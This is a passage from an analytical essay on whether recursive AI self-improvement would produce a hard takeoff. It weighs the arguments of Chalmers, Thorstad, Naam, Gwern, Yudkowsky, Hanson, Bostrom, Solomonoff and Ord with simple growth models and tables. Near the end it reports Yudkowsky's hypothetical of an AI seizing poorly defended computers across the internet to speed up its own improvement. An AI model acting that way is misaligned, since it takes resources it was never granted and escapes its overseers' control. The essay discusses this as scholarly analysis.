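Comparisons among people come closer to isolating the effect of brain size. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, so size statistically accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. Even this link may not be causal, since good childhood nutrition could improve both. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than others, and they aren't superintelligent. John von Neumann's scientific output was well over twice that of an average person, apparently without a brain twice the average size. Redwood Research calculates that if brain size did cause the correlation, a tenfold increase in training compute might bring a gain of two to six standard deviations. This is much more than Redwood's main estimate, and it assumes that the relationship continues far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

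The Moon landings exaggerate the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain, because people are more numerous and language lets them build on what others have learned. If the ability to accumulate knowledge explains most of the human advantage, that gain may be possible only once, and a further increase in brainpower might bring much less. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggests that people may have only begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another as machines might. But he concedes that going from no accumulation to a little could matter more than going from a little to nearly perfect.

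Culture must explain nearly all recent human progress, since brains have hardly changed, but it does not explain why chimpanzees never developed a comparable culture. Language models already get part of the advantage of culture from their training, and a larger model can't gain the same knowledge a second time.

### Thorstad's comparison

The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He cites Thompson and colleagues as evidence that exponential growth in hardware has produced at best linear growth in performance. If intelligence responds to hardware this weakly, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows faster than exponentially. He invites his opponents to name a plausible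 measure on which performance has consistently grown exponentially.

Chess strength is one such measure. A 33-million-fold increase in hardware is about 25 doublings, and at 73 Elo points per doubling, it would make a program about 35,000 times as strong, which is far less than the increase in hardware. METR's time horizon, introduced after Thorstad's paper, has also grown exponentially. Better software contributed to the progress on both measures. So Thorstad is right that performance has lagged well behind hardware, though "at best linear" is true only on some scales.

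Another reply is that a small gain on a test can mean a large gain in what gets done. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers a task with many steps, where a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then has an even chance of finishing a task of

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. With 99 percent accuracy, H is 69 steps. With 99.9 percent, it is 693. On a test of single steps, the better model has gained less than one percentage point, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, so it can't give exact predictions.

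This is a good reason not to infer from a flattening test score that progress has nearly stopped, but it doesn't show that the extra ability takes little compute. In the formula, doubling the task length requires roughly halving the error rate. If errors fell at the same rate as the reducible loss of MAI-Base-2, that would take 50 times the training compute. Nobody has shown that the two fall together, and errors on a particular task can fall much faster than the loss.

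A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, thinks the strongest arguments for an intelligence explosion don't depend on measuring intelligence. In the commenter's view, AI systems could supply orders of magnitude more research labor than people do, even if each doubling of intelligence were harder than the last.

### Reaching 2X with hardware alone

Doubling research output by running more copies takes at least twice the hardware, and making each system better takes more. If 2X means twice the strength in the chess sense, it takes about 3.1 times the hardware at 73 Elo points per doubling, or about 7.6 times at the rate of Braun's last tenfold increase. For AI research itself, Redwood Research suggests that the median employee of an AI company and its few best researchers might be about three standard deviations apart. If the best accomplish ten times as much as the median,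 doubling a system's output would take 0.9 standard deviations. That would require six to eight times the effective compute if a tenfold increase brings 1 to 1.2 standard deviations. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and if the best researchers accomplish more than that, the doubling would take less compute.

A well-funded developer could afford one such step, and perhaps two. But ten doublings of strength would take about 93,000 times the hardware, even at the better of the two chess rates. If hardware kept doubling every nine months, reaching that amount would take more than twelve years. Doubling the number of copies ten times would be quicker, but would still take about four and a half years if the capacity to run agents kept growing at its recent pace. Hardware could therefore supply the first 2X, but a hard takeoff would also need rapid improvements in software or far faster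 growth in hardware.

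## Does a smarter designer find the next step as easy as the last?

In the doubling argument, each round has a more intelligent designer than the last. If more intelligent minds are harder to design, each designer also has a harder job. Whether intelligence keeps doubling then depends on whether the designers' ability or the difficulty of the work rises faster.

### The proportionality thesis

According to the proportionality thesis, a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in design ability, which Chalmers measures by the most intelligent system a designer could create. So if one designer is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the most intelligent system it could create must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the other's.

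If the thesis is true, one successful step is enough for the whole series to follow. Suppose the best machine people can design is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best system that machine can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best people can design, which is the machine itself. The machine can therefore design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.

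The argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. Chalmers shows that it also works for any capacity other than intelligence that is "self-amplifying", meaning that it brings a proportionate ability to create systems with more of it. Programming ability might be an example. Abilities closely enough related to programming would rise with it, which he finds more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

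The thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another. Suppose four machines have intelligence 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the best machine each can design is the next one. The second machine is twice as intelligent as the first, and its best design is also twice as intelligent as the first's (8 against 4). On a scale that counts doublings, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second machine still scores twice as high as the first, but its best design scores only 50 percent higher than the first's (3 against 2). Chalmers accepts that the thesis depends on the scale and restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence.

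In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers describes a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested to him after a talk at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. So a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the pupils' brains limit what anyone can teach them. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone doesn't make an explosion likely. Good's argument also needs something about designing minds that makes the thesis true in that case.

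### Turing and the average person

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious way the thesis could fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

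Designers might also get stuck on a local peak, where every small change to a mind makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because a mind can vary in so many ways, which leaves many paths upward. Designers can also recognize a promising design that is very different from the current one and go straight to it instead of moving in small steps.

His positive evidence is brief. He expects a 10 percent rise in intelligence-related abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so that the next generation improves by much more than 10 percent. He says that even among people, relatively small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

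Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He grants that the thesis may have held then, but one early case can't show that it will hold through a long series of improvements. He also thinks it is a mistake to equate intelligence with design ability here, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

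Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, as his argument about self-amplifying capacities allows. Thorstad finds this version no better. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, so they may have had no design ability to compare with his. And the gap between Turing and an average person wasn't small, since his design is evidence that he was far more able.

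These objections seem right, and there is another. A computer that almost works is useless, so a slight difference in ability can determine whether a person produces a computer or nothing. A threshold like this makes small differences look enormous, but it doesn't show that someone as far above Turing as Turing was above the threshold would have made another leap of the same size. In Chalmers's favor, he doesn't need the thesis to hold indefinitely, since ten rounds of doubling would be enough. But the Turing example is no better evidence for ten rounds than for ten thousand.

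Chalmers doesn't claim to have settled the question. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his proof rules out such a series by requiring a minimum gain at each step. He is right, but whether each system could achieve that minimum remains open. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles responding to his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

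### A model of the rounds

A simple model shows how much depends on the thesis. Suppose the human team has intelligence 1 and can build a machine of intelligence 2 in one round. A designer of intelligence x does xᵇ times as much work in a round as the team, so if b is 1, a designer twice as intelligent does twice as much work. The work needed to design a mind of intelligence y is proportional to yᵃ, so if a is 2, a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design.

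One round of the team's work is enough for a mind of intelligence 2, so a mind of intelligence y takes (y/2)ᵃ times as much. Setting this equal to xᵇ gives the intelligence of the next mind:

y = 2x^(b/a)

Only the ratio b/a matters. The table shows four possibilities.

| | b/a = 0.5 | b/a = 0.9 | b/a = 1 | b/a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
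| After round 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| After round 3 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 8 | 27 |
| After round 4 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 16 | 279 |
| After round 10 | just under 4 | 91 | 1,024 | a 35-digit number |
| Ceiling | 4 | 1,024 | none | none |

The first doubling is the same in every column, so a laboratory that built a machine twice as intelligent as its staff would not know from that result which column applied to it.

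In this model, the proportionality thesis means that b/a is at least 1, and the doubling argument is the case where it is exactly 1. The column for 0.9 shows that intelligence can rise a great deal even if the thesis is false. At 0.9, each doubling of the designer's intelligence brings only nine-tenths of a doubling in the successor's, so successive rounds add 1 doubling, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These gains add up to ten doublings, the same thousandfold rise as in the doubling argument, but intelligence only approaches that level and takes 22 rounds to reach half of it. If b/a is 0.5, the gains add up to only two doublings.

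The size of the first gain matters as much. If the team can build only a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the ceiling is 2.6 when b/a is 0.9, and 1.21 when b/a is 0.5. The second figure is almost exactly what Chalmers's series of gains produces (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on).

The model assumes that b/a stays constant, but nothing guarantees that. A series could double five times and then stall because the next improvement needed a completely different kind of idea. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, since a ratio observed in one round may not hold in the next.

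### Naam's square root

The column for 0.5 matches Naam's 2014 argument that designing minds might be like the simplest methods in computational chemistry, where the work grows with the square of the size of the problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work as the team, so it can build a mind √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as itself. Naam's first post gave the successor only 70 percent of its designer's intelligence because he divided by √2 instead of multiplying. Gwern points out that this figure could not have been right in any case, because an AI can "design" a mind as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

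In his second post, which includes Baumbart's graph, Naam avoids this mistake and makes the better argument that each machine can surpass its designer, but by less each time. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, intelligence levels off at 4, and if it rises with the cube, at about 2.8. Naam concluded that "almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs".

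The conclusion is too strong even if we accept his assumptions. Suppose difficulty rises as intelligence to the power 1.1, slightly faster than linearly. The series then has a ceiling, but it is 2,048 times the team's intelligence, and the machines pass 1,000 times in the 25th round. People would probably call that a runaway if the rounds were short.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky and Naam disagree about what would count as a runaway. Naam objects to the word "singularity" because in mathematics it means a jump to infinity, and being twice as smart as a human doesn't let anyone become infinitely smart. Dvorsky answers that nobody claims it does, and that he is worried about an AI that gets very far above the human level fairly quickly. Gwern makes the same point with a runaway train, which has escaped its operators' control but doesn't accelerate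 to the speed of light. Dvorsky and Gwern have the stronger argument here, since a hard takeoff requires that intelligence can rise far above the human level, but not that it can rise without limit.

In his reply to Naam, Hertling agreed that there would probably be no hard takeoff, partly because an AI would need so long to test its improvements. But he thought Naam underestimated what would happen without one. The best chess program can run on millions of computers, so computers together have far more chess ability than all the strong human players. Similarly, if the first human-level AI needed 10,000 computers, better hardware might let it run on a single computer twenty years later. By then there could be a civilization of such AIs, even if none had designed anything much more intelligent than itself.

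Chalmers also thinks that speed and numbers could make up for a low limit on intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would be far beyond us even if its ideas were no better than theirs. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how quickly anyone can supply the necessary hardware.

### Where the ceiling comes from

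The ceiling at 4 arises partly because the model gives each designer only one round, on the same hardware as before, to design its successor from scratch. Gwern criticizes Naam's version for assuming a fixed amount of computation. An AI that gained less from each unit of computation could use more units, so the series would not have to level off.

Suppose difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, and the work done rises in proportion to both intelligence and hardware. For intelligence to double every round, each machine needs to do four times as much work as its predecessor. It is twice as intelligent, so it needs twice the hardware. By the tenth round, the machines would need 512 times as much hardware as the team used. So Gwern is right that the ceiling isn't inherent to intelligence, but Naam noted that his own curves left out new hardware. Without a very large supply of it, the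 machines would still fall behind the doubling pace.

A designer can also take longer. In the same case, a machine of intelligence 3 would need three rounds' worth of time to design a mind of intelligence 6, and a machine of intelligence 100 would need a hundred rounds' worth to design one of intelligence 200. Each would eventually succeed, so progress would slow but not stop.

Real designers inherit their predecessors' code, test results and failed experiments. Suppose all this earlier work counts toward the next design. The team does 1 unit of work and builds a machine of intelligence 2. That machine does 2 more units, for a total of 3. A mind of intelligence y still takes (y/2)² units in total, so the next machine has an intelligence of 2√3, or about 3.5. The ones after it have 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6. Intelligence grows without limit, but each round adds a little less than 2. Reaching 1,024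 therefore takes more than 512 rounds, compared with ten in the doubling argument.

This seems closer to how research works, though it is probably too generous, because some earlier work becomes useless when designers change their approach. It turns Naam's hard limit into slow growth, which matters for the distant future but does little to support the case for a hard takeoff.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

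The forum post *Why AI may not foom* offers a test for the case where effort accumulates. Suppose every possible improvement to an AI's software is ranked by how much it helps for the effort it takes, and the best are done first. The list is divided into tiers, so that completing each tier doubles the quality of the software. If a designer with software twice as good works twice as fast, the doublings come at a steady pace when each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress speeds up if the work less than doubles from tier to tier, and slows down if it more than doubles.

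Thorstad expects later tiers to be harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

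Thorstad also cites an economic review that treats computer chips as a prime example of declining research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end this took 18 times as much research as at the beginning. Yet there were about 21 doublings in that time, so the work needed rose by only about 15 percent from one doubling to the next. By the test of the tiers, that is far below the 100 percent at which progress would be steady. If each generation of chips had doubled the ability of the people or machines designing the next one, progress would have accelerated dramatically.

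A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make anyone twice as good at designing chips, so there was no such acceleration. But the calculation does show that falling productivity isn't enough to refute the proportionality thesis. Refuting it requires comparing how fast the difficulty rises with how much more a better designer can do, and Thorstad's evidence covers only the first. Most of the research he describes was done by people who were about as intelligent in the last year as in the first.

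Chips are also an unusually favorable example. *Why AI may not foom* contrasts them with compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. About thirty years of compiler research, up to 2001, made one typical kind of program 3.3 times as fast (about 1.7 doublings) and another 8.1 times as fast (about three), while chips went through about fifteen doublings. A compiler has to handle a huge variety of programs, so an improvement that helps one may do nothing for another. A mind has to handle even more variety, so compilers seem the better comparison, though neither is very close.

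The same post gives a reason later steps might be worth more. Intelligence could depend on several factors that multiply together, such as speed, memory and algorithm quality. A 20 percent increase in speed would then add more to a mind that already had a good memory and good algorithms than to one that didn't. This could partly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but we don't know by how much.

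### Does complexity theory set a limit?

More broadly, Naam thought that boosting intelligence could easily be the sort of problem, common in computer science, for which every known method takes enormously more time as the problem gets larger. The usual example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. In his debate with Dvorsky, Naam says that for NP-hard problems, exponentially more computing power brings only something like linear progress.

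Gwern lists the assumptions behind this argument and rejects all of them. The assumptions are that most of what an intelligent agent has to do is hard in the technical sense, that the best agent can then solve only slightly larger problems than the others, and that the advantage of doing so is small and will remain small.

Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, but most people are satisfied with a very good answer to an ordinary case. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, researchers have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most about 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. The theory also ignores constant factors, so two programs can belong to the same class even if one is a thousand times as fast as the other. Designers can sometimes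 change the problem too, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly to follow.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares the chess rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, with that of the best program of 2016. The program would score about 94 percent in a single game against him and win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Chess is a very hard problem in the technical sense, but computers still beat everyone at it.

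Gwern's best example is the brain. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, but intelligence doesn't seem to have risen in proportion. Returns have apparently diminished all along, yet the difference between cats and humans is still large enough that humans could go to the Moon.

This convincingly answers anyone who thinks complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible. It is less helpful with the doubling argument, because most of Gwern's examples are about what an intelligent agent could achieve in the world, not whether it could design a more intelligent one. Humans, for example, have used their advantage over cats to do many things, but they haven't designed better human brains.

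In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the assumptions that supported the idea of exponential difficulty. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver has to make each of many variables true or false so as to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support.

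The practical meaning of this is easy to exaggerate. A method can be faster than exponential in theory and still take too long to use, and it remains unknown whether every problem with easily checked answers can also be solved quickly (the P versus NP question). People were also able to solve large puzzles while the hypothesis still stood. Gwern cites a planning program that solved one with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, excluding setup time.

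Whether the hypothesis is true or false has little bearing on how hard it is to design minds. "Find a more intelligent mind" isn't a precise mathematical problem, so it has no known complexity class. Even if it had one, a designer would only need to find one better mind with reasonable effort, and then another. It wouldn't need the best possible mind, or a method that works in the worst case. We can learn almost nothing about how much effort each step would take from the hardest 3-SAT puzzles.

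### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, design faster computers or improve its own algorithms. Each of these gives it more or better thinking, which it can invest in the same way. Yudkowsky calls the gain from this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and an intelligence explosion depends on whether the returns are high enough to keep the process going.

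He compares the possibilities to the nuclear reactor in Chicago, where growth depended on whether each neutron led to more than one new neutron. The equivalent in the round-by-round model is b/a, the number of doublings that each doubling leads to.

If the returns are well below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Yudkowsky illustrates it with an AI that invests work w in improving itself but gains only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the AI gains about 6.908. If it adds this gain to the original investment and tries again, it gains 6.915, and a third attempt also gives 6.915. Reinvesting adds almost nothing because the logarithm barely changes when the investment rises by less than 1 percent.

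If the returns are slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", which resembles ordinary economic growth. People have been reinvesting their discoveries for centuries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or exploding. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, roughly, the view that there is no reason for this pattern to change when the researchers are machines. Yudkowsky answers that people could never invest the profits in their own brains. This is a good reason to expect higher returns from machines, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

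Yudkowsky argues that the returns are far above 1, relying partly on evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and natural selection didn't become more intelligent along the way. So if equal periods of selection brought similar improvements, each improvement wasn't much harder than the last, and a designer that was itself improving should have gone faster and faster. He admits that this account is incredibly oversimplified.

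The reasoning is sound, but it depends on measuring how much each period improved the mind, which nobody can do precisely. *Why AI may not foom* adds that evolution could improve many things besides the brain's algorithms. For example, cooking gave our ancestors' brains more calories, and neurons may have become denser or better connected. An AI confined to rewriting its own software would have fewer ways to improve.

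An unconfined AI could choose among several kinds of improvement. Yudkowsky argues that with a given amount of computing power, it would gain more from running faster or larger minds than from running more minds, and most from running better-designed ones. Unlike uranium in a chain reaction, it would also look for a way around any obstacle. So the process need not end when one kind of improvement becomes much harder, if another is still easy. He thought Hanson's forecasts were too low because Hanson counted only the gains from adding more minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible.

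Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about how to use past trends. Yudkowsky borrows a point from the economist Robert Lucas, who observed that an established relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down when the Federal Reserve began to rely on it. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects the trend in computer chips, which human researchers produced, to speed up if AI systems take over all the research. Hanson prefers to work with measured quantities and distrusts new abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases.

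Yudkowsky seems right that the old trends wouldn't continue unchanged, and Hanson seems right that we can't infer from this what would replace them. Past research is better evidence about how quickly problems get harder than about how much more a superhuman designer could do. Even direct observation might not settle the question soon. Suppose the first machine is twice as intelligent as the team. If its successor is 1.87 times as intelligent as the machine, b/a is 0.9 and the gains are shrinking; if it is 2.14 times as intelligent, b/a is 1.1 and the gains are growing. To tell these cases apart after two rounds, researchers would have to measure intelligence to within a few percent.

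## How quickly would the rounds follow one another?

The round-by-round model gives the number of rounds but not how long each one takes. A hard takeoff also depends on the length of the first round and on whether later rounds are shorter or longer.

### The growth equation

Many economic models of self-improvement describe the pace with the same equation that came up with chess ratings:

dA/dt = kAʳ

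A is capability, on any chosen scale, and the constant k sets the overall speed. If the growth exponent r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 1.41 if r is 0.5, and by 2.83 if r is 1.5.

Each doubling also requires twice the gain of the previous one, since going from 1 to 2 adds 1 and going from 2 to 4 adds 2. The more capable system makes progress 2ʳ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

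| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year | Longest first doubling that fits ten into a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years | 8.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | 4.9 days |
| 1 | equal | 10 years | 36.5 days |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 110 days |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years | 183 days |

When r is more than 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, capability reaches infinity after about 3.4 years.

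The exponent r alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff is hard. If the first doubling takes a year, no value of r can produce a thousandfold rise within that year. But with r at 1.5, the first five doublings take 2.8 years and the next five take six months, so a takeoff could be soft for almost three years and then become hard.

Ord explains how economists arrive at r. In a standard model of research, progress depends on the number of researchers L and on what they have already discovered:

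dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and usually less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential if β is positive. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and A is how efficiently they use those chips, then the number of researchers, L, grows in proportion to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2.

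### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book has a more general equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. He expects optimization power, the effort put into making the system more intelligent, to rise once AI reaches the human level, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the AI itself does much of the work. He thinks recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve, could well be low at that point. If a takeoff consists of ten equally long doublings, they come about every seven hours in a fast takeoff lasting three days, about every ten weeks in a moderate one lasting two years, and every five years in a slow one lasting fifty years.

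If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence, Bostrom's equation becomes the growth equation, and r depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, r is 2, and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, r is 0, and growth is linear.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Bostrom comes closest to a number when he discusses human organizations, where he says a vast amount of effort improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps no more than a couple of percent a year. Without units, Bostrom's equation is compatible with any result. When researchers work hard on a system, we can say its recalcitrance was high if it barely improves and low if it improves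 rapidly. To predict how fast it will improve, we would have to measure recalcitrance in advance.

Benthall tries to do something like this for one ability, prediction. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence could improve by calculating more accurately or more quickly, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can only improve until they are perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions before it has seen any data. Better data has no such limit, but it has to come from outside the system.

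This is a good argument that a program confined to rewriting itself must eventually stop improving, but it doesn't establish how soon. A program that uses its hardware very inefficiently could double its performance several times before it got near the limit. Benthall also shows that growth becomes linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion. That follows, but linear growth can still be fast. A system that gained a hundred times the human team's intelligence every month would be a thousand times as intelligent as the team in ten months.

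### "Peter out" or "go FOOM"

Yudkowsky thinks a soft takeoff would require an unlikely coincidence. According to his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), self-improvement should either "peter out" or "go FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid takeoff. He expects progress to speed up once the researchers themselves are improving, so growth would stay exponential only if diminishing returns exactly cancelled the extra feedback.

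In the growth equation, growth is exactly exponential only if r is exactly 1, and Yudkowsky is right that this would be a coincidence. But a soft takeoff doesn't have to be exponential. For any r between about 0.7 and 1.55, ten doublings take roughly 3 to 30 times as long as the first one. If the first doubling takes a year, the takeoff lasts 3 to 30 years, so the range of r that gives a soft takeoff is quite wide. If it takes a week, the takeoff lasts 3 to 30 weeks, which is a hard takeoff for nearly all values of r in that range.

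So the claim depends at least as much on the starting speed as on the exponent. One commenter called the choice between petering out and exploding a false dichotomy, because the constant that sets the speed of growth can take any value. He or she asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate that constant. Another commenter, Phil, objected that someone who refuses to make quantitative predictions can't say that a takeoff might last a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that we can estimate how small a target an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth even if we can't predict its path. In his view, speeds that people can follow are a small part of all possible speeds, just as temperatures that people can survive are rare in the universe.

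Phil's reply to this seems right. People do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and the AI depends on the human economy for some time afterwards. Its starting speed is therefore one people can follow, rather than a random draw from all possible speeds. Whether people can keep following it depends on how large r is and how long the feedback lasts.

Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and thinks self-improvement would amplify them, so he declines to predict the course of a takeoff mathematically. In one of his examples, an AI calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years, then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Elsewhere in the post, he supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself. At that rate, the fifty years would become five, which is still too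 slow for a hard takeoff. But each later improvement would also apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, so it might lead to more new improvements than before.

He expects the real takeoff to begin when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a leading textbook on it. Phil pointed out that this might give people years or even decades of warning, since they would see the AI acquire other skills first.

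### Rounds that keep getting shorter

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early calculation of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Computers had been improving exponentially for decades while people did the research. Solomonoff asked what would happen if machines took over that research and ran on the computers they were improving.

Ord gives a simplified version in which computers double in speed every two years when the work is done at human pace. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they never take more than four years in total:

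2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

In practice, the rounds could not keep getting shorter forever. If making and installing the new machines takes three months, for example, no round can take less than that.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished, with no minimum | Finished, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | year 3 | year 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
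| 4th | 16 | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
| 5th | 32 | year 3.875 | year 4 |
| 10th | 1,024 | a day and a half before the end of year 4 | year 5.25 |
| 20th | about 1 million | two minutes before the end of year 4 | year 7.75 |

The minimum doesn't affect the first four doublings. After that, growth is merely exponential, at four doublings (a factor of 16) each year. That is still very fast, but the last six of the ten doublings take eighteen months instead of about three. With a minimum of one month, the last five would take five months. Someone who knew only about the first four rounds couldn't tell which of these three cases applied.

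Solomonoff's own model is more complicated because it includes money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the research community is its normal size, and falls proportionally faster as AI systems enlarge that community. The speed of the takeoff then depends on spending. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the initial price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the community in the model becomes infinitely large after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half.

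Most of the growth comes at the very end. In the 11-year case, Solomonoff's equation implies that the community reaches ten times its original size only about 14 months before its size becomes infinite, and a hundred times only six weeks before. Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had arrived in time. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

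### When does growth reach infinity?

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, so every gain immediately speeds up the next one. But real systems improve in steps. A better training method doesn't help researchers until they have used it to train a model. If the researchers are AI systems, their intelligence stays the same until then. Ord shows that the generation time, or how long each step takes, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

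Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the total length of the rounds is infinite, only finitely many can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. But if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every finite level before that time is over.

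The total time is finite only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an infinite time even though their lengths approach zero, while rounds of length 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already noticed this difference in Solomonoff's model. Machines would reach infinite speed in a finite time if their speed rose with the square of the generation number, but not if it rose only in proportion to that number.

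If rounds shorten too slowly, no gain in capability can make up for it. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the version used here, the first round in each case takes a month and capability starts at 1.

In one case, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies capability A by 2ᴬ. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048 in less than two months, but it does not reach infinity at any finite date. In the other, the rounds shrink very slightly faster. The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability reaches infinity after about 100 months, but it takes nine and a half months to gain 10 units and more than eight years to reach 1,000.

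The process that produces a hard takeoff never reaches infinity. Ord's theorem matters for models that predict an infinity, but it doesn't rule out a very rapid finite rise.

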